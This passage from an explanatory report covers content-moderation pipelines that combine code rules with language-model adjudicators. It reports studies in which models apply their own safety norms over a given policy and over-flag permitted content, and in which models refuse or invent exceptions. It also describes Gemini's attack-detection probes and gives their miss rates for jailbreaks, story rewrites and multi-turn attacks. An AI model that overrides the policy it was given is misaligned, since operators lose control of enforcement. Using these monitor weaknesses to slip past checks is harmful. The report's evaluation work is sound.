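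Song and colleagues later interviewed five moderators and found out why errors lasted so long. Two of the five tested their rules by posting from fake accounts, which let them try only a few made-up posts. After a rule went live, moderators noticed the bad posts it missed when users reported them. They would find a wrongly removed post only if its author complained or they read through the log, which one of the five admitted to rarely doing. Another sometimes could not tell which word in a comment had triggered a rule.

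### ModSandbox: testing a rule before use

Song and colleagues built ModSandbox to show moderators a rule's likely errors before it affects anyone. A moderator imports old posts from the community and writes a rule, and the software marks every post the rule would catch. The moderator can also sort posts into two collections, those the rule should catch and those it should leave alone. Bars show what share of each collection the current rule catches. When a rule has several parts, the software counts the hits for each part and highlights the words responsible. In one example, the word "work" caused many of the unwanted hits.

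To find errors that the moderator has not yet noticed, the software ranks posts by meaning:

1. A language model called Universal Sentence Encoder turns each post into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The software averages the vectors of the posts that the rule should catch.
3. It measures how close every other post's vector is to this average.
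4. Posts that the rule missed but that lie close to the average go to the top of a list of possible misses. Posts that the rule caught but that lie far from the average go to the top of a list of possible false alarms.

The model only sets the order in which the rule's author reads posts. It doesn't produce the final verdicts, so its mistakes waste some reading time but cannot remove a post. The ranking is less reliable when violations come in two very different kinds, because their average may resemble neither. Similarity in meaning also tends to reflect the topic, so a post that condemns a scam may rank close to the scam itself.

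Ten moderators tried the system, seven from Reddit and three from Korean online communities. Five had experience configuring Automod, four of them only occasionally, and the other five had done it once or never. They worked with a week of posts from r/cscareerquestions and with made-up rules, because real rules would have exposed them to slurs. One task was to detect posts asking how to get a computing job without a computing degree, so that Automod could reply with a link to the forum's FAQ. These posts are hard to detect with keywords because people who mention a degree may or may not have one.

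With ModSandbox, the participants found errors more easily and wrote more elaborate rules that picked out the target posts more precisely. But the study was small, and participants first wrote their rules in a basic version that offered only browsing, sorting and search, then improved them in ModSandbox. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

### Rules Hub: from keywords to intent

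In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, a tool that could make much of this rule-writing unnecessary. Moderators state a rule in plain language, and a language model (a model adjudicator, in this report's terms) judges whether a post or comment breaks the rule's intent. Moderators choose whether the tool queues a suspected violation for review or removes it immediately. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that Reddit had tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities, and that moderators can try a rule on older posts before switching it on and read logs of why it acted. Automod users lacked much the same aids. They matter even more here, because nobody can predict a language model's verdicts by reading the rule.

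Reddit plans to eventually move Automod's enforcement work to Rules Hub and two other tools, while keeping Automod's other functions. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit has promised not to change existing enforcement until it and its moderators have tested the replacements.

Some moderators objected, including one quoted in Scott's newsletter *Reddit mods*, who wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. Scott also quotes Reddit's vice-president of community, who conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing Automod, though migration remained the goal. The newsletter is the only source for these quotations, but Reddit has acknowledged the general problem elsewhere. It indicated in Android Authority that Rules Hub was not ready to replace existing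 systems in larger or more complicated communities. In its September changelog, republished in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), Reddit announced that a better model would let Rules Hub cover "some rules it couldn't previously support".

Better models will probably widen that coverage, but some rules are a poor fit for this approach however good the model is. For example, enforcing a limit of one post per week requires counting the author's recent posts. Code can do that exactly, while a language model that sees only the new post can't do it at all. Language models are better than code at judging whether a post breaks a rule against insults, so a community with both kinds of rule has good reason to keep both kinds of grader.

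### A routine for testing a rule

The builder should first run the new rule on a few weeks of past content without acting on the results. This will immediately reveal a serious error such as the "IT" rule. The builder should set aside some of the items and not look at them while adjusting the rule, because it is easy to keep adding exceptions until the rule fits only the items used to adjust it.

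Next, a reviewer reads a random sample of the hits. If a sample of 100 contains no false positives, the true share of false positives among the hits is probably below about 3%. Sampling each word or pattern separately helps, because a combined sample can miss one bad entry among many good ones. The reviewer also needs to see the context. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 Reddit moderators and found that most regularly left the review queue to look at the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier decisions.

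Finding misses takes more effort. The invented deterministic check from the first section missed 400 violations in a stream of 100,000 items. That is about one in every 250 items it did not flag, so a person who read 500 of those at random would expect to find two. User reports, a similarity ranking like ModSandbox's, or a model adjudicator's disagreements with the rule will turn up misses much faster. But each favors certain kinds of misses, and only a random sample gives a fair estimate of recall. The builder should add every confirmed error to a permanent test set and run the rule on the whole set after each edit.

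When a rule first goes live, sending its hits to a review queue is safer than removing them outright, because reviewers can then see the false positives. Fixing a rule later does not reverse its past decisions. Automod, for example, applies a changed rule only to new posts, so someone has to restore the posts the old version wrongly removed.

Finally, the rule needs a review date and a named owner, because checks go out of date even when the policy stays the same. Mastercard began issuing numbers in the 2221–2720 range in 2017, and an older card check that matched only the prefixes 51 to 55 would have missed them without raising an error.

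## Choosing and instructing the model adjudicator

Code settles two of the bank's five propositions. The other three need a model: whether a reply is about investments (I), whether it contains threatening language (T), and whether it quotes that language in order to report it (Q). The bank can train a classifier on labelled replies, or give a language model the written policy and have it judge each reply.

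### Classifier or adjudicator

A trained classifier is fast and cheap to run, but it needs labelled examples of violations, which are expensive to collect when violations are rare. If one reply in a thousand contained a real threat, the bank's staff would have to read about a million random replies to find 1,000 threats.

A model adjudicator needs labels only for testing, but each verdict costs more. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) put the cost of judging 4,000 posts with Google's Gemini 3.5 at $26 to $49, depending on how much of the policy the prompt included. The upper figure is about 1.2 cents a post. A bank could probably afford that rate for its chat assistant, but a platform with 100 million posts a day would pay more than $1 million daily.

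Classifiers can also be more accurate. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight adjudicator in two sizes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training a dedicated classifier where a complex risk justifies the effort.

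Classifiers are bad at switching policies. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect its own list of harms, on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. They scored it by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama Guard scored 0.14 with Meta's list of harms in the prompt and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, a general model, scored 0.44 with the same Bluesky policy. Training on one list of harms seems to have made Llama Guard worse at applying another.

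The bank can choose between a classifier and an adjudicator for each proposition. Investment questions are common and their definition rarely changes, so a classifier would suit I. Threats are rare and depend on who is speaking, which favours an adjudicator for T and Q.

### What goes in and what comes out

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts the policy in the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions, and the item in the user message. It recommends four parts for the policy: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and four to six short borderline examples.

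The builder also chooses the form of the answer. A single 0 or 1 is quickest. Adding the number of the broken clause lets the builder catch verdicts that are right for the wrong reason, such as flagging the scam reply for its quoted threat instead of its card number. The model can also give a short reason, which according to OpenAI makes it work through the policy more carefully. (Whether such reasons can be trusted is a matter for a later section.)

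OpenAI advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence in a conflict and where to send unclear cases. Its model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words) work best. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's, so a platform would have to condense its policy or split it between prompts.

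The order of the policy text may matter too. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) recommends listing what a category excludes before what it includes. Willner and Chakrabarti, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook, based this on experience and on experiments for which they gave no figures. Their sample hate-speech policy has a separate category for hateful language inside a passage that explains a wider situation, much like the exception in clause (c).

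### Why gpt-oss-safeguard scored both 46% and 83%

In one test, OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies in a single prompt and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels matched the human-checked ones for every policy. The other measured F1 on two public datasets, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, which consists of users' messages to a chatbot.

| Model | Every policy right | F1, 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
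|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

Much of the gap between the first column and the others probably comes from the scoring. If a prompt contains ten policies and the model judges each correctly 93% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right on only 0.93^10, or 48%, of items. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the model's accuracy on each one. The datasets also differ, and F1 doesn't count compliant items that were correctly passed, so neither figure is the share of correct verdicts.

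The first measure suits a grader that must report which rules an item breaks. A grader that only blocks content can still block the right item when it names the wrong rule. The extra training helps on both measures, but far more on the first, where the 120b model gains nearly 14 points.

### The whole policy or one rule per call

OpenAI found that each policy added to a prompt slightly lowers accuracy. The obvious alternative is to make a separate call for each rule. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, compared the two methods on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation came with three policies: one of independent rules, a longer one that added exceptions and conditions, and one that restated such rules in an invented vocabulary, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. The model had to name exactly the set of rules that the conversation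 broke:

| Model and method | Independent rules (about 16) | With exceptions and conditions (about 29) | Invented vocabulary (about 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule per call | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule per call | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

If errors were independent, GPT-5.5's whole-policy scores in the first two columns would both imply that it judged about 96% of rules correctly, so its drop from 54% to 35% may come mostly from the longer list of rules. The same calculation for gpt-oss-safeguard gives 94% and then 87%, so exceptions and conditions lowered its accuracy on individual rules.

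Separate calls helped the smaller model most, as decomposition did in SCOPE. But this approach takes 16 to 33 calls instead of one. Zhang and colleagues also supplied each rule with the related parts of the policy, so the models did not have to find them. They used language models to write the policies and decide the correct labels. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they sampled, but some of the apparent errors may still be faults in the benchmark.

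Liu and colleagues at Meta used a prompt that covers several policies in one call and has the model return a separate true or false for each. The bank could ask for T and Q in the same way, which would keep the two answers visible without doubling the number of calls.

### Written rules or precedents

A prompt can also include past decisions, alongside the written rules or in place of them. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on 4,000 Bluesky posts they labelled themselves. When they added detailed rules with exceptions to a bare list of labels, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%.

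As precedents, the models received ten moderated posts for each label and ten safe posts. On the 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with typical examples of each violation, while Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. These figures are uncertain because only 27 of the random posts broke the policy. Gemini found about 18 of them and Bluesky's system about three. Gemini's lead over Bluesky's system is real, but the sample is too small to show whether the policy or the examples work better. Cost favors the written policy, since using examples made Gemini 2.7 times as expensive to run and GPT-5.6 32 times as expensive.

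Choosing the examples most similar to the post under review made results worse, because the models flagged too much. However, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) found that similar examples could help a great deal. It tested two "System One" models, Jev and Laya, on five benchmarks. These models accept written instructions as a language model does, but return a choice, a probability or a score directly instead of generating text.

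Two of the benchmarks required the model to name the broken rule or answer that there was none. PluRule pairs a Reddit comment that broke a community's rule with one from the same discussion that did not. HateModerate uses 41 categories from Facebook's hate-speech policy. The models received either the rules alone or the rules plus the five most similar past decisions, with the same list of possible answers both times. The share of exactly right answers was:

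| Benchmark | Jev, rules | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six large communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PluRule, test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| HateModerate | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents clearly helped Jev, but its score was still low. A grader that always answered "no rule broken" would score 50% on PluRule, and GPT-5.2's best published result on the test set is 57.7%. Given only the rules on HateModerate, Laya flagged every violation but named the right category for only about one in ten.

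The two studies probably disagree because they used different mixes of examples. Majumdar and colleagues drew their similar examples only from posts that Bluesky had moderated, so violations heavily outnumbered the ten safe posts. Mazzoni and Failla's precedents could be either violations or compliant items. A builder who adds precedents should therefore include compliant near misses, such as a reply that quotes a threat to warn a customer.

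Precedents can make the text of the rules nearly redundant. When Mazzoni and Failla limited Jev's answers to the rules found in the precedents, adding the rules' full descriptions changed its score from 72.5% to 71.1% in the six large communities and from 50.9% to 50.8% on HateModerate. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that relies on precedents even more. It decides each verdict by a vote among similar past cases, without calling a language model at that stage, and moderators change the policy by relabelling the stored cases. However, precedents carry old mistakes forward, and a new clause has no precedents. For the bank, a written rule with a few borderline examples is the better starting point.

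### CoPE: training a small model to follow the text

A builder who wants low cost and a changeable policy can use a small model trained specifically to follow policies. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 9 billion parameters, built from Google's Gemma 2, that returns a single 0 or 1 in under 200 milliseconds.

Contradictory example training shows the model the same post under several policies that require different labels. An insulting post might break a broad hate-speech policy but comply with one that bans only violent threats. A model that considers only how offensive the post looks will mislabel it under one of the two policies.

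This works only if each policy has one clear reading. To check that, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each policy. An automated tool labelled the same posts under both versions, and people reviewed only the posts whose labels differed, then clarified the policy. They repeated this until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeded 0.9. Any builder can run the same test on an adjudicator's prompt. A verdict that changes with a paraphrase is often a sign of an ambiguous clause.

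| Test set | CoPE, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |
| Ethos (public hate-speech set) | 84% | 84% |

The first five sets are internal. Chakrabarti and colleagues kept the test posts and policy variations out of training, but a model may still benefit from having learned policies in the same format. On Ethos, CoPE only tied with GPT-4o, and it beat two fixed-policy classifiers, Llama Guard 3 by one point and ShieldGemma by two. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results don't show how CoPE compares with current models. The method also leaves out policies on which careful readers disagree, such as a rule that replies must be respectful.

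Newer small models take a similar approach. *SingGuard* (2026) found that putting a new policy in the prompt did not guarantee that the model would judge by it, so it also trained the model on the same content under different rules. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compresses the model's reasoning into ten internal steps that it never writes out. Its 4-billion-parameter model averaged 84.5% accuracy across several policy benchmarks and ran about 11 times faster than a similar-sized model that reasons in text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes an open model that accepts custom policies, images and several languages, with optional written reasoning.

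### The errors to expect

Adjudicators are good at recognising violations in unfamiliar words. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1,000 posts that resembled moderated ones but that Bluesky had not moderated, and judged that 35% of them broke the policy. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 found 87% of those violations at a precision of 80%. Bluesky's working system of software and human moderators had missed all of them, but comparing the two would be unfair because the sample included only posts that Bluesky had left alone.

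Model adjudicators typically err by applying their own safety norms instead of the policy. *GMP* (Dong, She et al., 2026) tested this by asking more than 20 models to judge the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, each of which allowed everything it did not forbid. The rules for shopping reviews banned all insults, while those for an esports chat banned insults about gender and some kinds of hate and discrimination but allowed ordinary trash talk. GPT-4.1's precision was 72% under the shopping rules and 51% under the esports rules, so about half of the texts it flagged under the esports rules were permitted.

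Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training that overrides the rules. Some of the drop reflects a lower base rate, since they counted about 1,150 violations of the shopping rules in the texts and just over 400 of the esports rules. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of six models from 0.58 to 0.61, which suggests that part of the problem is understanding the rules.

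Models rarely over-flag content unless it looks bad. On a separate GMP task with 1,400 texts, most models correctly passed more than 93% of the harmless ones. When given the full written policy, none of the four main models that Majumdar and colleagues tested flagged any of 1,000 posts from news outlets, universities and similar organisations. The false positives to look for are offensive texts that the policy allows.

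Some models err the other way. On CoPE's harassment test, every post that GPT-4o flagged was a violation, but it found only 17% of the violations. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found 87%, but only 35% of the posts it flagged were violations. A model can also invent an exception, as the bank's adjudicator did for the card number. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the policy is only one layer of instructions, below those of the model's developer. They argue that a prompt alone cannot guarantee how the model will behave.

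Adjudicators also miss the less common violations when a text contains several. The GMP task with 1,400 texts required the model to list every violation type in each text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 when Dong and colleagues pooled all the labels, but 0.54 when they gave each of the 12 types equal weight. Insults appeared in 575 texts and drug abuse in 34, so the pooled score mostly measures success on common violations. Scores for the rarest types are noisy, but the same gap appeared across the models.

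A model sometimes returns no verdict. The general-purpose gpt-oss-20b gave no usable answer for 92% of those 1,400 texts, often returning an empty reply. On SafePyramid, the version trained for moderation refused only 4% of the time and GPT-5.5 refused 8%. Software should never record a refusal as "compliant", because the worst content is probably the most likely to cause a refusal.

Finally, verdicts can vary with small changes in wording, and they can vary between runs, as the Tile-match results showed for Gemini and GPT-5.5. More reasoning does not always help. It improved GPT-5.5's results on SafePyramid's interacting rules but changed little on independent ones. On the GMP task of listing violations, turning on DeepSeek-v3.1's reasoning mode lowered its equal-weight score from 0.57 to 0.47. Across GMP, it also raised the average response time from 10 to 70 seconds. A builder should test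 the model with and without extra reasoning on the policy in question.

### Clause (c) without its exception

Suppose the bank's prompt is only "Flag any reply that contains threatening language." It omits the exception for quotation, so an adjudicator that follows the prompt perfectly will flag the scam warning. Running it five times and taking the majority verdict won't help, because the mistake is in the instruction.

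In an invented example, 10,000 replies include 10 that contain real threats and 100 that quote a threat in order to report it. If the adjudicator flags 9 of the real threats and 95 of the quotations, its precision is 9 out of 104, or about 9%, before counting any other false positives. If correcting the prompt reduces the flagged quotations to 5 and the adjudicator still flags the same 9 threats, precision rises to 64%.

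A corrected prompt could read:

- Does not violate: the assistant repeats someone else's threat in order to report it.
- Violates: the assistant makes a threat of its own.
- If a reply does both, it violates.
- Example, compliant: "The message 'pay by Friday or we will hurt your family' is a known scam."
- Example, violation: "That message is a scam, but pay your overdraft by Friday or we will hurt your family."

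The model will still make some errors when given this prompt and the customer's message. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only attributed it to someone else or had denied it. They also found the opposite mistake, in which a model applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, despite other evidence that the exception did not apply. The second example in the prompt guards against this second mistake.

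The faulty prompt could easily pass a routine test because its 95 wrongly flagged quotations are less than 1% of all replies. A random sample of 200 replies would contain about two quotations. The bank should therefore write test items for each exception, including quoted threats, real threats and replies that contain both.

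## Combining verdicts in sequence: vetoes, second opinions and cascades

The bank's formula combines answers to different questions, but a builder may also have two graders for the same question. For example, the bank could keep its old phrase list for threats and add a model adjudicator. It would then need a rule for items where the two disagree.

The invented stream from the first section, which has 100,000 items including 1,000 violations, shows what each rule does. The deterministic check has 60% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the model adjudicator has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. Their errors are at first assumed to be independent, so a mistake by one grader on an item does not change the chance of a mistake by the other.

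### Vetoes and second opinions

The strictest rule lets either grader block:

```
if check(item) or model(item):
    block
else:
    pass
```

A violation gets through only if both graders miss it, which happens to 40% × 10%, or 4%, of violations, so the pair catches 960. It also blocks about 2,077 clean items, nearly all because of the model.

The most lenient rule requires both to agree:

```
if check(item) and model(item):
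    block
else:
    pass
```

This catches 60% × 90% of the violations, or 540, and blocks only about 2 clean items.

A third rule lets the check override the model:

```
if check(item):
    block
else:
    follow the model
```

With yes-or-no verdicts, the results are the same as when either grader may block, and the rule mainly determines which grader's verdict is final. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a software company's coding recipe, has a model label a text "safe", "review" or "block", after which code searches for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. A match can only raise the verdict to "block". In the recipe's example, the model labels a friendly product comment "safe", but the code blocks it because it contains an email address, and keeps the model's reasoning in the record. This rule suits the bank's clause (a), where the model invented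 an exception for the customer's own card number.

The reverse arrangement lets the model overturn the check:

```
if check(item):
    follow the model
else:
    pass
```

The results match those of requiring the check and the model to agree, but the model reads only the 699 items that the check flags. The model would clear the bank's scam warning, but it never receives the 400 violations that the check missed. Some answer-checkers in mathematics also use a model to correct an over-strict rule, as a later section explains.

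Finally, disagreements can go to a person:

```
if check(item) == model(item):
    follow their shared verdict
else:
    ask a person
```

The person receives 420 violations and about 2,075 clean items, which take about 42 hours to review at one minute each. If the person is always right, the system catches 960 violations with about 2 false alarms. Disagreements in which only the check flags the item are a better use of that time, since 38% of those 157 items are violations, compared with 15% of the 2,338 that only the model flags.

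### Savings come from clearing items

In a cascade, a cheap grader clears most items and sends the rest to a costlier one:

```
if cheap_score(item) < cutoff:
    pass
else:
    follow the model
```

Suppose the first stage has 98% recall and forwards 10% of clean items to the model. The model then receives 980 violations and 9,900 clean items, 10,880 in all. It catches 882 of the violations and wrongly blocks about 198 clean items.

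| Arrangement | Violations caught | Clean items blocked | Model calls | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 900 | 1,980 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Either may block, check first | 960 | 2,077 | 99,301 | 0 |
| Both must agree, check first | 540 | 2 | 699 | 0 |
| Disagreement goes to a person | 960 | 2 | 100,000 | 2,495 |
| Cascade with a clearing stage | 882 | 198 | 10,880 | 0 |

Putting a block rule in front of the model saves almost no money here, because a rule that fires on 699 items still leaves 99,301 for the model. At 1.2 cents a call, the upper figure from the previous section, the block rule cuts the bill from $1,200 to $1,192, while the clearing stage cuts it to $131. When violations are rare, nearly all the money goes on judging harmless items, so the first stage has to be good at recognising them.

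Such a stage needs very high recall, since no later stage can catch a violation that it clears. Its precision can be poor, and in the example about 90% of what it sends on is clean. The phrase list is unsuitable for this stage because clearing everything it doesn't flag would miss 40% of violations.

### When both graders make the same mistake

Independence is usually a bad assumption. A quoted threat contains the same frightening words for the phrase list and for the model. Let *a* and *b* be the two graders' false-positive rates and φ the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no linear relation. The share of clean items that both flag is:

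ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With φ at only 0.1, the rule that requires agreement blocks about 46 clean items instead of 2. Correlation also weakens the rule that lets either grader block, because both graders miss the same violation more often. At the same φ, that rule catches about 945 violations instead of 960.

The cascade has a similar problem. The 9,900 clean items that the first stage sends on are the ones that look most like violations, so the model will probably flag more than 2% of them. In the worst case, all 1,980 of the model's false alarms are in that group. The cascade would then be as imprecise as the model alone, though it would still run the model on far fewer items. A builder should therefore measure the model's error rates on items the first stage sends on, because its rates on random items can be badly misleading.

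Adding more models helps less than simple voting arithmetic suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

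All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the majority vote and independent judges.

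The task was not policy compliance, and Kohli deliberately included many contested items, so the numbers may not carry over, though the general pattern probably does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. A better second model from the same developer could therefore add less than its accuracy suggests. Code and a language model probably share fewer mistakes than two language models do, but the builder can check by running both on labelled items and counting the items both get wrong.

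### Setting the thresholds

A first stage that returns a score can settle cases at both ends and send on only the middle:

```
if score <= low:
    pass
elif score >= high:
    block
else:
    follow the model
```

The simplest choice is a confidence band. The builder sends the next grader every case that scores within a fixed distance of the cut-off the first grader would use alone. The band need not be symmetrical when one kind of error is worse than the other.

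A better method puts a cost on each outcome. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives the expected costs for an item with probability *p* of being a violation:

- Leaving it up costs *p* × the cost of a missed violation.
- Removing it costs (1 − *p*) × the cost of a wrongful removal.
- Sending it to a person costs a fixed amount.

The best choice is the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that a missed threat costs the bank 20 units, a wrongful block 5 and a review 1, and that *p* is the probability that an item is a threat. Leaving the item up has an expected cost of 20*p*, which is less than the cost of a review when *p* is below 5%. Blocking it has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*), which is less than the cost of a review when *p* is above 80%. Items between 5% and 80% go to a reviewer. Without reviewers, the bank would block items when *p* is above 5 / (20 + 5), or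 20%, and leave the rest up.

This works only if the scores are true probabilities. Yadav tested a System One model, which returns probabilities instead of text, on 142,658 online comments. When the model reported a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of human raters had called it toxic. The bank's rule would block at 97% but refer the case to a person at 49%. Fitting a correction to human labels halved the average gap between the model's probabilities and the human ratings on ordinary traffic.

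The builder can also skip the formula and try many thresholds on a validation set, a labelled sample kept apart from the training and final test data. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used a validation set to decide when to send a moderation model's verdict to a person. A small second model was trained to predict whether the verdict was right from the moderation model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had flagged the evidence or policy as unclear. With GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, this method sent 148 items for review, compared with 331 for the best simple confidence measure.

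They report that the router cut the expected cost to $38, compared with $132 for the simple measure and $127 for no review at all. Those savings are overstated because their formula adds the cost of every error that slips through and also subtracts the cost of every error a reviewer catches, which counts each catch twice. If each catch counted once, the router would cost about as much as no review, and the simple measure would cost more than $200. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so a review pays for itself only when the verdict is at least 64% likely to be wrong. The router is still clearly better than the simple measure, but at that price most reviews cost more than they save.

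A low-confidence verdict is a reason to ask a second grader only if the second grader is likely to do better. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove that the best policy sends on an item when:

P(second grader is right) − P(first grader is right) > cost of the second grader

Ordinary confidence thresholds leave out the first term. They work well if the second grader is about equally accurate on everything. They can fail if it is good at only some kinds of item, or if the labels are so noisy that neither grader can do better than chance. They can also fail when live traffic differs from the training data, because the first grader's confidence may no longer reflect its accuracy in the same way.

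With more than two stages, the builder should choose the thresholds together. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) runs a small model on short extracts, then the same model on the full document, then a large model on whatever remains. Loosening the first threshold uses up some of the errors allowed for the whole cascade and changes which documents reach the second stage. The method tests pairs of thresholds and picks the cheapest pair that passes a statistical test of accuracy, measured as agreement with the large model. If a cascade agrees with the large model on 95% of items and the large model is wrong on 10%, the cascade is guaranteed to be correct on only 85% of items.

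### Probes and language models for Gemini

Google DeepMind built a cascade to detect prompts that ask its Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage, a "probe", which is a small classifier that reads the internal values Gemini computes while processing a prompt. Gemini computes those values anyway, so the probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model. The second stage, a separate Gemini model prompted to detect attacks, judges only prompts whose probe score is between two thresholds.

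They chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Ordinary prompts had the largest weight because attacks are rare. The weights greatly affect the error rates. In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of 1, and the main probe design flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts but missed 16.7% of short attacks. With the weight at 5, it flagged 0.7% of those prompts and missed 8.6% of those attacks.

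The probe and the language model had different weaknesses:

| Error on the test data | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary short prompt | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses an attack inside a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses an attack that uses a known jailbreak | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
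| Misses an attack rewritten as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

That is a good situation for a cascade. Sending the uncertain prompts to Flash produced a lower weighted error than either grader alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. (The paper gives the share of prompts sent on as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.)

Sending more prompts to Flash than the optimum raised the error again, even though Flash is the better grader overall. This follows from the rule that Jitkrittum and colleagues proved. Once Flash has judged the doubtful prompts, the probe is confident and usually right about the rest, so Flash is more likely to add a mistake than to correct one. If the cascade sends every prompt on, it is the same as using Flash alone. The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the exact optimum and the size of the cascade's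 lead over Flash are uncertain. Neither stage handles determined attackers well, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not much reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Two-stage video moderation at TikTok

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok uses on its live traffic. The first stage, called the "router", keeps a bank of known high-risk videos. It turns each new upload into a vector and sends it to the next stage if it is close to a video in the bank. Moderators can cover a new kind of violation by adding examples to the bank, without training a new classifier.

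The second stage, the "ranker", is a language model with 7 billion parameters that also accepts images. TikTok trained it on 300,000 examples, a third of them moderation cases and the rest video captions and questions about images. It answers "Yes" or "No", and the software converts the probabilities of those two words into a score.

The router removed 97.5% of traffic, and the whole system cost 1.5% as much as running the language model on every video. In a live experiment on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos, and precision improved by 19%. On test videos, the ranker's best F1 was 61%, compared with 37% for a conventional classifier.

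None of these figures measures the system's recall. Wang and colleagues drew their test videos from the router's output, so the test could not include violations that the router had discarded. If the router discards 20% of violations, the system cannot catch more than 80%, however good the ranker is. They acknowledge that the router may miss violations but do not estimate how many. Labelling a large random sample of discarded videos would give an estimate.

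### Where people fit

Human review is the most expensive stage, and a model can help in several positions around it. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content using Large Language Models*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) at Google tested five such positions with PaLM 2, a 2023 model. Most of the tests used comments that Google's reviewers had already labelled, with equal numbers of violating and compliant comments for each of four policies.

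| Model's position | Result |
|---|---|
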